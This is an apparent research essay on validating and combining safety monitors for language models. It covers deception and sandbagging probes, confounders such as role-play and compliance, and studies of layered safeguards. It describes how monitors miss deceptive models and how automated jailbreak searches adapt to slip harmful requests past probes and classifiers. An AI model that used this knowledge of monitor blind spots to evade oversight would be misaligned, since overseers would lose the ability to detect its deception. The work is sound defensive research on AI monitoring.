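Suppose every deceptive reply in a training set comes from a model playing a character, and every honest reply from a model answering as itself. A probe can then separate the two groups perfectly by detecting role-play, without responding to deception. Cross-validation won't expose the problem, because the held-out replies have the same confounder. In the fourth approach, the developer tests every candidate for confounders like this one, then chooses only among those that pass.

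Testing comes first because the other three approaches cannot detect a confounder present in all of the developer's data. It also leaves fewer candidate probes, so the developer compares fewer sets and is less likely to pick one that did well by luck. The tests often take little effort, since many need only safe cases, such as harmless role-play, which are far easier to collect than real examples of sabotage.

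### How many probes come to share one confounder

*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes often classify accurately while relying heavily on confounders. The confounders in a pool of probes often come from how researchers make the training examples. In this diagram, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

```
                          +--> label "deceptive" --+
instruction to deceive ---|                        |--> probe 1, probe 2, probe 3 ...
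                          +--> role-play wording --+
```

Suppose a researcher instructs a model to deceive, labels its replies "deceptive" and trains probes on the activations. The instruction also changes the wording of the replies, so a probe can use the wording to predict the label. This confounder is in the training data, so probes that use different layers, random seeds or training algorithms can all pick it up.

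A confounder can also come from the monitored model itself. Developers train models both to follow instructions and to be honest, so a dishonest answer usually breaks a rule as well. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that dishonesty and rule-breaking may therefore look alike in the activations. If so, even probes with quite different training data could share this confounder.

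### What each selection method does with a confounded probe

In the example with four invented probes, adding the weak probe C (*d* = 1, uncorrelated with A) to A raised the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.943, and mRMR ranked C as the best probe to add to A. Suppose that C detects only role-play, and that its gap of 1 exists only because the deceptive training examples contain more role-play than the honest ones.

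The best weights for A and C are 2 and 1. If role-play is equally common in both classes in deployment, C's gap disappears. The score 2 × A + C then has a gap of 4, a variance of 5 and an AUROC of 0.897, which is worse than A alone. If role-play is more common among honest cases, so that C's gap becomes −1, the AUROC falls to 0.829.

Joint prediction favours C because role-play predicts the label in the available data. mRMR favours C for the same reason and also because C overlaps so little with A. Sound probes for the same behaviour may well correlate with one another, so a redundancy penalty can favour a confounded probe just because it is unlike them. Keeping one detector for each behaviour doesn't prevent this mistake either, since the developer may unknowingly keep a role-play detector as the one for deception.

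When differently named probes share a confound, their agreement is also easy to mistake for strong confirmation. Suppose three probes each flag 90% of deceptive cases and 10% of honest ones, and one case in 1,000 is deceptive. One alarm raises the probability of deception from 0.1% to 0.9%. If the probes were independent within each class, three alarms would raise it to 42%. But if all three respond only to role-play, the second and third alarms add no information and the probability stays at 0.9%.

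### A probe for a confounder can help, while the relation holds

Probe D also measures something other than the behaviour, but it is useful because the fitted score A − 0.7 × D subtracts the effect of emotional language on A. Whether this still works in use depends on what changes. If *ρ* is the within-class correlation between A and D, the variance of the fitted score is

1 + 0.7² − 2 × 0.7 × *ρ* = 1.49 − 1.4*ρ*,

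while the gap between the classes stays at 2. With *ρ* = 0.7, as in the training data, the variance is 0.51 and the AUROC is 0.976. Now suppose that the noise in A comes from technical jargon in the new data, to which D doesn't respond, so that *ρ* is 0. The variance rises to 1.49 and the classes are only 2/√1.49 = 1.64 standard deviations apart. This gives the AUROC of 0.877 mentioned earlier, below A's 0.921. Subtracting D now adds noise to the score instead of removing it.

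A different change makes D more valuable. Suppose safe cases become more emotional by one standard deviation, and A responds to emotional language as before. A's average on safe cases rises by 0.7, which cuts its gap from 2 to 1.3. The fitted score doesn't change, because D rises by 1 and its weight of −0.7 cancels the increase in A.

| Change in use | AUROC, A alone | AUROC, A − 0.7 × D | False alarms, A alone | False alarms, A − 0.7 × D |
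|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.921 | 0.976 | 1% | 1% |
| A and D become uncorrelated | 0.921 | 0.877 | 1% | 8.7% |
| Safe cases become more emotional | 0.821 | 0.976 | 5.2% | 1% |

The false-alarm columns assume that the developer set each threshold for a 1% rate before the change. D protects the system when the confounder becomes more common, but harms it when A's noise starts to come from somewhere else. A developer who rejected every probe that doesn't respond to the behaviour would lose this protection. It would be better to label D as a correcting probe and keep checking its correlation with A. The developer can do this with unlabelled traffic, and can drop D if the correlation falls below 0.35.

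### Comparing a probe with the words of the text

The easiest validity test is a text-only baseline. The developer trains a simple classifier on word counts from the same examples and compares its accuracy with the probe's. If the accuracies are about equal, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that it detects anything beyond vocabulary.

Public datasets often don't allow this distinction. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) ran one pipeline on 26 public safety datasets. On 14 of them, the study could score a bag-of-words classifier, which sees which words occur but not their order, and every score was between 0.70 and 1.00. The study had already excluded another dataset for using a single template and leaking 53.6% of its labels between the training and test sets.

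*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes that detect harmful requests with a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. On test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts, the probes were over 98% accurate, and the classifier was 84% to 100% accurate, mostly above 95%. These datasets are too easy for accuracy to show whether the probes rely on the same words as the classifier or reach the same answers through different features.

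XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, is harder because the same alarming words appear in both classes. For example, it pairs a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four Qwen and Llama models and tested them on types of prompt left out of training. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier.

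Tsatsos then applied the XSTest-trained classifiers to 2,474 prompts from other sources. Most came from OR-Bench, which contains both toxic requests and benign ones that sound harmful, and the rest were ordinary instructions. The probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, while the text classifier reached 0.640. The Llama probe outperformed the text classifier by only 0.03. At their default threshold, the four probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. The probes evidently respond to more than individual words, but they respond partly to whether a prompt sounds harmful. The text classifier was also a weak baseline, because it learned from 450 prompts and ignored the meaning of sentences. A fine-tuned language model might have matched the probes.

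A developer can also remove text that gives the behaviour away and measure how much of the probe's accuracy remains. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* did this for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Filtering out text such as system prompts or the model's written reasoning lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

Removing text can disturb the activations, so the same study's other experiment, which used models trained to show a behaviour without mentioning it, is more convincing. On these models, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.51, which is close to chance.

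*The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing the most predictive words caused a still larger drop for probes of malicious intent, from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10. This supports the claim that the probes depended on those words. If the probes had merely lost their evidence, though, we would expect an AUROC near 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means that malicious prompts nearly always scored lower than benign ones, so the deletion must have reversed the signal rather than erased it.

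It is sometimes fine for a probe to depend on text. If a model writes in its reasoning that it plans to fail a test on purpose, that sentence is excellent evidence of sandbagging. But a text monitor could also find it, so the probe would add little to a set that already contains one. Neither the probe nor the monitor would catch a model that never writes the plan down.

Beating the text baseline also does not show that a probe detects the intended behaviour. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The main dataset had 1,000 answers given under an honest system prompt and 1,000 under a deceptive one. The probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.998, and on the two largest models the text-only classifier did worse than chance. However, 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" answers were correct, because the model had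 failed to lie. The probes separated these correct answers from honest answers as well as they separated real lies, so they were detecting the instruction to deceive, or perhaps an intention to follow it, rather than a false answer.

The position of the best layer can also suggest that a probe is reading something other than the behaviour. Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one, to reduce the direct influence of the system prompt. With all layers included, the median best layer in the 4-billion-parameter model was the sixth of 34. This implies that some very early layers did about as well as the layer Kumar chose, where the AUROC was 0.998. A model has done little processing by that point, so a near-perfect score there probably reflects the prompt's wording more than any decision to deceive.

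### Matched controls

In a matched control, the developer changes the behaviour while keeping the suspected confounder the same, or keeps the confounder in cases where the behaviour is absent. This is a more direct test than a text baseline, but the developer has to guess the confounder first.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt and keep the rest, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original malicious prompts and ordinary harmless ones. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless rewrites. After GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of them. Both versions were harmless, so the difference must come from the form of the request. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of safe XSTest prompts that contain alarming words.

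Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, built similar tests for two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B, one trained on instruction pairs and the other on role-playing scenarios. In every test case the model was openly doing what the user had asked, so any flag was a false positive. Each probe flagged 87% to 100% of cases in four of the test sets, which included sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, and an actor reciting a lie in rehearsal. Each flagged fewer than 36% of cases in which the model translated or paraphrased a lie.

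These results suggest that false content alone doesn't trigger the probes, because the translated and recited lines contain similar lies. The framing of the task seems to matter at least as much. In another set, the model spoke as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, and the role-play probe flagged 96% of cases while the instruction probe flagged 4%. A developer who measured only overlap could take this disagreement as a reason to keep both probes, even though every alarm on this set is false.

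Another kind of control is to rewrite the same request in different formats. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studied two probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The researchers rewrote ordinary requests as benchmark questions, for example with four multiple-choice options. They also rewrote the requests in free form, to separate the effect of the exam format from the effect of rewriting. Both probes classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as real use. This is consistent with the probes responding to exam-like formatting, although the model may also have failed to recognise those prompts as tests.

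The most thorough controls come from von Klinski and colleagues. They tested eight linear probes from earlier work, along with a version of one of them adapted to chat. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, each of which answered factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first test, each answer kept the system prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character's prompt. In the second test, they put the true and false answers after the same character prompt, so a probe could not use the prompt to tell them apart.

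They also built tests in which a suspected confounder favours the false answer. In the compliance test, for example, the model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", is in the wrong brackets, and the incorrect answer, "[11]", is in the right ones. A probe that tracks compliance instead of truth will score the second answer higher. The table gives AUROCs for telling true answers from false ones on Llama 3.3 70B.

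| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements outside a chat | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
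| Characters with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" or "no" to being a helpful AI | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" or "no" to being deceptive | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

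A developer who chose a probe by its score on the first test would pick the one trained on characters with a reason to lie, which scored 0.941. When the prompt was held constant, three other earlier probes beat it. The probe based on "Did you lie?" scored nearly as high on the first test but well below chance when the prompt was held constant.

In the compliance test, eight of the nine earlier probes ranked the false answer above the true one in most comparisons. Their training data ranged from simple facts to role-playing, so this supports the idea that a model's own training can give many probes the same confounder. A vote among them would probably have been wrong but looked reliable because they agreed. The ninth probe reached 0.956, but it ranked every case backwards in another test, so its success here is not evidence that it detects truth.

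The compliance test is deliberately extreme, because truth and obedience always conflict in it. A score below 0.5 shows that obedience influences a probe more than truth does, but the probe may still carry information about truth. The definition of a lie is also debatable. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the normal assistant would say, even when the model is playing a flat-earther on request. They defend this on safety grounds, since the user receives the same false information either way, but a developer may not want an alarm every time a fictional character says something false.

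Passing a matched control rules out only the confounder that the control targets. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the compliance test and on the tests for the answer's probability and the character's private beliefs. But its AUROC was 0.171 when true and false answers had the same character prompt. The researchers conclude that other confounders probably remain to be found.

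### Leaving out a whole dataset

Cross-validation usually divides each dataset between training and testing, so quirks of the dataset appear on both sides. A stricter method is to train on all sources but one and test on the one left out. The developer doesn't have to name a confounder in advance, because the new source is likely to lack some of the accidental correlations in the old ones.

Wang and colleagues trained probes on seven models, using harmless instructions and one of two sets of harmful questions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on familiar data, but caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two unseen sets. Much of this drop may be due to phrasing, since the new harmful requests were mostly instructions, like the harmless training prompts.

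The result may also exaggerate how much worse the probes became, because accuracy depends on the threshold. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and found that it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The AUROCs on OR-Bench were still between 0.669 and 0.840, so the probes kept some ability to rank toxic prompts above safe ones. A developer should report AUROC alongside recall at the old threshold, since a new threshold can fix low recall caused by a shift in the scores but can't improve a probe's ranking.

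Kumar tested whether deception probes survive a change of dataset or writing style. A probe trained on instructed lies in the 27-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.147 on MASK. For the style tests, the models gave honest and deceptive answers in eight styles, such as formal, poetic and sarcastic. The AUROC of the same model's probe fell from near-perfect to an average of 0.485, which is no better than chance.

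Passing this test is weaker evidence if all the datasets have the same flaw. For example, the probes in *The Illusion of Intent* often do almost perfectly across datasets but do far worse when the predictive words are removed. Kumar's datasets all use system prompts to produce deception, so even a probe that worked on all of them might fail on a model that deceives without instructions.

The developer also needs safe and unsafe cases from each source, because otherwise a probe could separate them by source alone. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish three types of reasoning, using a different benchmark for each type. The probes were 100% accurate, but accuracy fell to chance after they removed the effects of source, number of answer options and response length. They conclude that the probes detected the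 format of the task. But each source contained only one type of reasoning, so removing the effect of the source also removed all the information about the type. The experiment therefore can't establish whether the probes detected the format or the type of reasoning.

### Ablation and steering

The tests so far measure what a probe's score responds to. Ablation and steering instead test whether the model uses the probe's direction to produce its behaviour. If *v* is the probe's weight vector scaled to length one and *h* is an activation vector, the two interventions replace *h* with

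*h* − (*v*·*h*)*v* for ablation, and *h* + *αv* for steering.

Ablation removes the component of the activations along the probe's direction. If the model then stops deceiving, it probably needed that direction to deceive. Steering pushes the activations along the direction with strength *α*. If the model then deceives more often, the direction can influence deception. The researcher has to compare both effects with those of random directions, because any large enough disturbance changes what a model does. The researcher should also check that the model keeps its general abilities, since a broken model also deceives less.

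Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work on refusal as a good example. Researchers found and removed a direction in several open models. The models then stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general tests hardly changed. By contrast, Sahoo and colleagues found that steering along their reasoning directions had no clear effect compared with steering along 20 random directions (*p* = 0.286).

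Neither intervention tests the probe's accuracy. A direction that controls deception in one type of prompt may give many false alarms in another. A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because the best direction for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best one for changing it. Gupta and colleagues accept that failed steering doesn't show that a feature is useless for detection, though it weakens claims about mechanism. For detectors of harmful requests, it isn't clear what the intervention should change, since the harmful behaviour is the user's.

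### Does a detector have to be causal?

Many developers would reply that a detector only needs to predict. A smoke detector doesn't respond to fire, but it is useful because fires nearly always produce smoke. Kumar makes a similar argument for probes that detect an instruction to deceive, which could warn that a model is operating under deceptive instructions even when its answer is correct. If a developer is worried about that situation, showing that the model uses the probe's direction would add little.

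A signal with no causal role in a behaviour may stop predicting it when the data changes. Smoke is a reliable sign of fire because burning produces it, whereas role-play accompanies deception in a training set only because of how someone wrote the prompts. A model that deceives unprompted gives Kumar's probes no deceptive instruction to detect, and Kumar leaves open whether they would work on it.

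The evidence supports this answer, but doesn't show that causal tests are the best way to deal with the problem. Tsatsos ran no causal tests, yet his probes performed about as well on models that developers had fine-tuned from the original ones. AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Moving from XSTest to OR-Bench lowered the original probes' AUROC by 0.09 to 0.24. A developer can therefore learn more about whether a detector will work on new data by testing it on new data than by steering the model.

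Gupta and colleagues take a middle position, in which the evidence needed depends on the claim. They consider observed behaviour enough to justify monitoring or further investigation, but would require causal evidence for a high-reliability safety case (a formal argument that a system is safe) that has to hold when the data change. This seems about right for choosing detectors. A probe that has passed good controls can go into the set without causal evidence, but the developer shouldn't then claim that it detects an intention to deceive.

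Individual contributors to AI safety forums have proposed standard audits that combine text baselines, controls, ablation and steering, with a fixed pass mark for each. The pass marks are based on a handful of probes, and there is no good evidence yet that probes which pass such an audit miss fewer unsafe cases later.

### Rejecting a probe or retraining it

Rejecting every probe that fails a test could leave the developer with none, since every earlier probe that von Klinski and colleagues examined failed at least one of theirs. Retraining a failed probe on data that break the accidental link is often better. They trained their own probe on true and false statements, as some of the earlier work did, but added questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer. Answering these questions truthfully means disobeying the prompt, so obedience no longer predicts truth. The probe scored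 perfectly on the confounder tests, but it was designed to pass them. Its AUROC of 0.976 with character prompts is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters.

Kumar also retrained the probe with added examples in four styles and tested it on the other four. On the 27-billion-parameter model, average AUROC on the unseen styles rose to 0.983. But the retrained probe also used a different layer, where a probe without any style training already reached 0.921. Most of the recovery from the earlier collapse to 0.485 therefore came from changing the layer, although Kumar attributes the collapse entirely to narrow training data. Varied training added 0.062, which is still a worthwhile gain because it required only some extra prompts. *The Illusion of Intent* reports from a preliminary pilot that training on pairs with the same vocabulary but different intent also helps.

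Once the developer has used a control to retrain a probe, a pass on that control is little evidence about whether the probe relies on unknown confounders. The developer therefore needs to keep at least one dataset and one set of controls out of both training and selection.

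## Whether detectors that look different miss different cases

A developer who can't directly measure how often detectors miss the same unsafe cases may instead choose detectors that look different, such as a probe and an external classifier, or probes on distant layers. This works only if detectors with different designs miss different unsafe cases. The evidence on that is mixed, partly because researchers have measured several things and called them all diversity.

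### How correlation affects joint misses

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of unsafe cases that two detectors miss. Write down each detector's results as a list with a 1 for every miss and a 0 for every catch, and let *φ* be the correlation between the two lists. Then

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *φ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the share of cases that two independent detectors would both miss. The second is the covariance of the lists, since √(*p*(1 − *p*)) is the standard deviation of a list in which a share *p* of the entries are 1s. The formula is exact as long as both detectors are tested on the same cases.

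If two detectors each miss 10% of unsafe cases, they jointly miss 1% when *φ* is 0 and 5.5% when *φ* is 0.5. The second detector catches 90% of the first one's misses when *φ* is 0, but only 45% when *φ* is 0.5, so correlation halves the gain from adding it. With equal miss rates, the gain disappears only when *φ* reaches 1. The developer still has to weigh any gain against the second detector's false alarms.

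When two detectors have different miss rates, one can be completely redundant even if the correlation between their misses, *φ*, is well below 1. Suppose the first detector misses 10% of cases and the second misses 50%, including every case that the first one misses. The second detector adds nothing, yet *φ* is only 0.33, the highest value possible with those miss rates. A developer can't rank pairs by *φ* alone, so they should calculate the joint miss rate.

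Two detectors can also have highly correlated misses without working in the same way. Suppose 10% of unsafe cases are hard, and each detector misses 82% of the hard cases and 2% of the others, independently of the other detector within each group. Each detector then misses 10% of all unsafe cases, both miss the same 6.8%, and *φ* is 0.64. This correlation arises because some cases are hard for both detectors, so a third detector with a new design would do no better if the same cases were hard for it.

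### Seven safeguards around one model

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, by Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed, is the most careful attempt so far to measure whether different safeguards for language models miss different cases. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. Three were trained detectors: a guard model (an external classifier with 8 billion parameters) and two linear probes, one on a middle layer and one on an early layer. Two were filters, one that flagged text to which Vicuna assigned low probability and one that flagged unusual tokens. The last two changed how Vicuna answered. A system prompt encouraged refusal, and an aggregator ran several altered copies of each prompt and followed the majority response.

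An automated search then tried to get 100 harmful requests past each safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed counted a breach when the safeguard let an attempt through and Vicuna also gave a harmful answer. They repeated the whole process three times and separated three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **Shared vulnerability by behaviour.** The search works against each safeguard separately and can reword a request for each one. Do the same harmful requests eventually get past both?
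- **Joint failure on one input.** Both safeguards see the same wording. Do both fail? This is the quantity in the formula.
- **Failure of the assembled system.** The search works against all the safeguards at once. How often does it succeed?

Two safeguards can share a vulnerability without both missing the same wording of a request. For example, one request might get past safeguard A in one wording and past safeguard B in another, while each safeguard catches the wording that the other misses.

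To measure how much correlation the search produces by itself, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it three times against Vicuna with no safeguard. The breaches in any two runs had an average correlation of 0.620. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Only five pairs were above 0.620, by at most 0.026, and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.343 wide. The results therefore don't show that any of these pairs shares more vulnerability than two runs with no safeguard. Without those runs for comparison, a developer might mistake the correlations for evidence of shared blind spots.

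Much of the correlation arose because some requests were harder than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each request's difficulty by how often the search got a harmful answer from the unprotected model. Holding difficulty constant cut the average correlation among the 15 pairs by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. This makes sense given how they define a breach, because if Vicuna readily answers one request and always refuses another, every weak safeguard will seem to fail on the first and succeed on the second.

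The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.014 to 0.110, among the lowest in the study, but these don't show that the other safeguards caught what it missed. The guard model had a breach rate of 3%, while the likelihood filter's was 72%. With those rates, the correlation (*φ*) between the two can't exceed about 0.11, and it was 0.110. So nearly every request that got past the guard model must have got past the filter too.

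### The same inputs, and the assembled system

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often safeguards fail on the same prompt by running every safeguard on all 800 final prompts from one round of searches. They also ran Vicuna on these prompts without any safeguard.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, of 800 | Breach rate | Correlation with no safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
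| Early-layer probe | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Unusual-token filter | 7 | 72.8% | 0.981 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 71.1% | 0.942 |
| Refusal prompt | – | 71.3% | 0.645 |
| Aggregator | – | 57.0% | 0.440 |
| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% | 0.071 |

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe look very different, but their failures had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked anything. A developer who penalised overlap in failures would drop one as a duplicate and might keep the other, although both were useless on these prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend always including a run with no safeguard.

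A detector can also block many prompts without preventing many breaches. In a repeat of the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts. Breaches with the probe in place had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model, so nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The unusual-token filter blocked only 295 prompts but changed the outcome more often, with a correlation of 0.520.

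The developer might estimate the combined system's breach rate by counting the requests that got past every safeguard when each was tested separately. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, this estimate was 47.3% on Vicuna, but the actual rate was 57.3% when the search targeted all six together. The best of the six had a rate of 64.7% alone, so combining them helped, but less than half as much as the estimate implied. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs, and none had a lower breach rate than its stronger member. The two probes together had a breach rate of 74.7%, compared with 72.7% for the better one alone.

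All seven safeguards together, including the guard model, had a breach rate of 2.3%, against 3.0% for the guard model alone. This difference is too small to distinguish from chance, but adding the other six raised the share of harmless requests left unanswered from 26% to 83%. Unprotected Vicuna refused 8%. The harmless requests in this test set closely matched the harmful ones. On this evidence, a developer would keep the guard model and drop the other six.

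The guard model did much worse against a second kind of search, even though this search tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts per request. The breach rate with the guard model rose from 3% to 19%, barely below the 22% with no safeguard. The refusal prompt, which had made no difference against the original search, now had the lowest breach rate, at 7%. Which safeguard was worth keeping therefore depended on the kind of attack, and a developer who tested against only one kind would not have found this out.

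The study cannot rule out real differences between pairs. Its intervals are 0.343 wide, so a pair could share considerably more vulnerability than the reference without the experiment detecting it. Both target models are small and old, there were only 100 harmful requests, and every attempt was a single message. On Llama-2, the reference ranged from 0.171 to 0.504 between pairs of runs, which is too unstable for any comparison. An automated grader decided which answers were harmful, and it gave a different verdict on 4.7% of repeated judgements. However, when a human annotator relabelled many of the uncertain answers, none of the 15 pairs remained above the reference.

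Alotaibi and Ahmed also point out that their method works best on weak safeguards. A safeguard that stops almost everything leaves too few failures to correlate. The study therefore provides little evidence about the strongest detectors, which a developer would most like to combine.

### A probe and an external classifier that complement each other

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives more encouraging results for stronger detectors. Researchers at Anthropic compared a linear probe on activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 with two external classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from a model about a third its size. All three screened for requests and answers related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

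The test data were about 7,000 exchanges from people Anthropic had asked to try to get past its safeguards. None of these people had contributed training data. The researchers set every detector and combination of detectors to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, then measured how many harmful exchanges got through.

To combine two detectors, they used a weighted average of the scores before conversion to probabilities:

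combined score = *αz*₁ + (1 − *α*)*z*₂.

The probe and the Haiku-based classifier together let through the fewest harmful exchanges, far fewer than either did alone. Combining the two external classifiers helped only modestly, even though the second one cost much more to run than the probe. The researchers chose each pair's *α* on the test data, which makes the results slightly too favourable. But equal weights were close to the best for the winning pair, so this probably matters little.

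The probe's scores also had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than the smaller external classifier's scores did, which supports the idea that the probe uses different information. All three detectors were trained on exchanges from the same distribution, and a constitutional classifier labelled the probe's training data, so a developer can apparently get useful variety without collecting separate data for each detector.

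Rank correlation is only indirect evidence about joint misses, though, because it measures whether two detectors order all the exchanges similarly, including those both catch easily. Two detectors could order the easy exchanges quite differently and still miss exactly the same harmful ones. The improvement in detection at a fixed refusal rate is stronger evidence, because the combined score must have caught harmful exchanges that each detector missed on its own.

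### From the test to production

Like Kramár and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers tried a cascade, in which the probe checks every exchange and the external classifier runs only when the probe's score passes a low threshold. On the test data, the cascade missed fewer harmful exchanges than the Haiku-based classifier alone, at about a hundredth of the cost.

The production version for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the external classifier 0.45. In a month-long trial on real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the external classifier and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the external classifier cleared nearly all of the exchanges it received. The external classifier can catch an exchange to which the probe gives only a moderately raised score. But a cascade loses some of the benefit of having two different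 detectors, because the external classifier never receives exchanges that the probe scores as clearly safe.

The low flag rate isn't itself evidence that the detectors complement each other, because an earlier cascade of two external classifiers, with no probe, refused only 0.036% of traffic in its first week. The clearest improvement in the version with the probe was that it used about an eighth of the compute.

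Tests by people trying to get past the whole system don't settle the question either. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the production version, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the earlier cascade. At the earlier rate, 1.7 vulnerabilities would be expected in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could easily be chance. Still, the production version did well against people actively looking for its weaknesses, which a fixed set of old exchanges cannot test.

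### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how strong the detectors were. Every detector in the Anthropic comparison could catch harmful exchanges at a very low false-alarm rate. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, four of the seven safeguards blocked almost none of the shared Vicuna prompts. Two such safeguards miss the same cases because each misses nearly everything, so the result is weak evidence about combining a good probe with a good classifier.

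The inputs differed as well. Alotaibi and Ahmed let the search adapt to each safeguard, whereas the Anthropic exchanges were fixed in advance and not designed to evade the new probe. The middle-layer probe on Vicuna blocked 89% of the harmful requests in their original wording, but none after the search had adapted to it. The Anthropic probe might have complemented the external classifier less well if the test exchanges had come from people trying to evade the probe. The production tests include such adaptation, but only against the complete system, so they can't show what the probe contributes.

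Anthropic's probe also monitored both the request and the answer as Claude wrote it, while the Vicuna probes scored only the prompt. Some attempts look harmless until the model starts to respond.

The two systems also combine their detectors differently. The Vicuna system blocked an attempt if any safeguard flagged it, whereas Anthropic averaged the scores, so it could act on two that were only slightly raised. A developer who blocks whenever any detector fires shouldn't expect the same gain as Anthropic.

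The two studies also made different comparisons. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared each pair with having no safeguard and tried to remove the effect of difficulty. The Anthropic researchers compared one pair of detectors with another on the same exchanges. Some exchanges were probably hard for all three detectors, which would have raised all the correlations, but this wouldn't explain why the probe and an external classifier were less correlated than two external classifiers. Their result supports choosing the probe over a second external classifier, at least for weapons-related misuse and detectors of this quality. It doesn't show how many cases both detectors would still miss, or whether another pair would do better.

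### Detectors that look alike

Detectors that look similar can also be useful together. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) trained probes to detect unsafe prompts on every layer of nine models with about 1 to 70 billion parameters. All of a model's probes used the same training prompts and the same token, the last one before the model starts to answer. A second logistic regression then combined the scores from all the layers.

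They tried this with two ways of scoring each layer: ordinary logistic regression and the mean difference, which measures how far a prompt's activations lie along the line from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. The table gives averages over the nine models. For the unfamiliar benchmarks, Sim and Park trained on six of seven public datasets and tested on the one left out.

| Detector | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | Recall at 5% false alarms, familiar benchmarks | AUROC, unfamiliar benchmarks |
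|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 68.6% | 0.842 |
| All layers, logistic regression | 0.954 | 74.7% | 0.889 |
| All layers, mean difference | 0.911 | 57.4% | 0.889 |

Combining layers with logistic regression raised the AUROC on familiar benchmarks by only 0.013, but it caught about 6 percentage points more unsafe prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate and nearly 8 points more at a 3% rate. So the layers were not fully redundant, even though they shared a model, a token and a training set. The gain could come from one layer catching what another misses, but the fitted weights could also be cancelling noise that several layers share.

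Using more layers isn't enough by itself. On familiar benchmarks, the mean-difference method with all the layers together did worse than logistic regression with the best single layer. A developer would gain more on those benchmarks from choosing a good training method than from adding layers.

The two multi-layer detectors, one using mean difference and the other logistic regression, had the same average AUROC on unfamiliar benchmarks, but they were weaker on different datasets. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, the mean-difference detector scored 0.877 and logistic regression 0.799. On DoNotAnswer, a set of requests that a model should decline, logistic regression scored higher, at 0.933 compared with 0.868. The detectors used the same activations and labels, and differed only in how they separated safe from unsafe.

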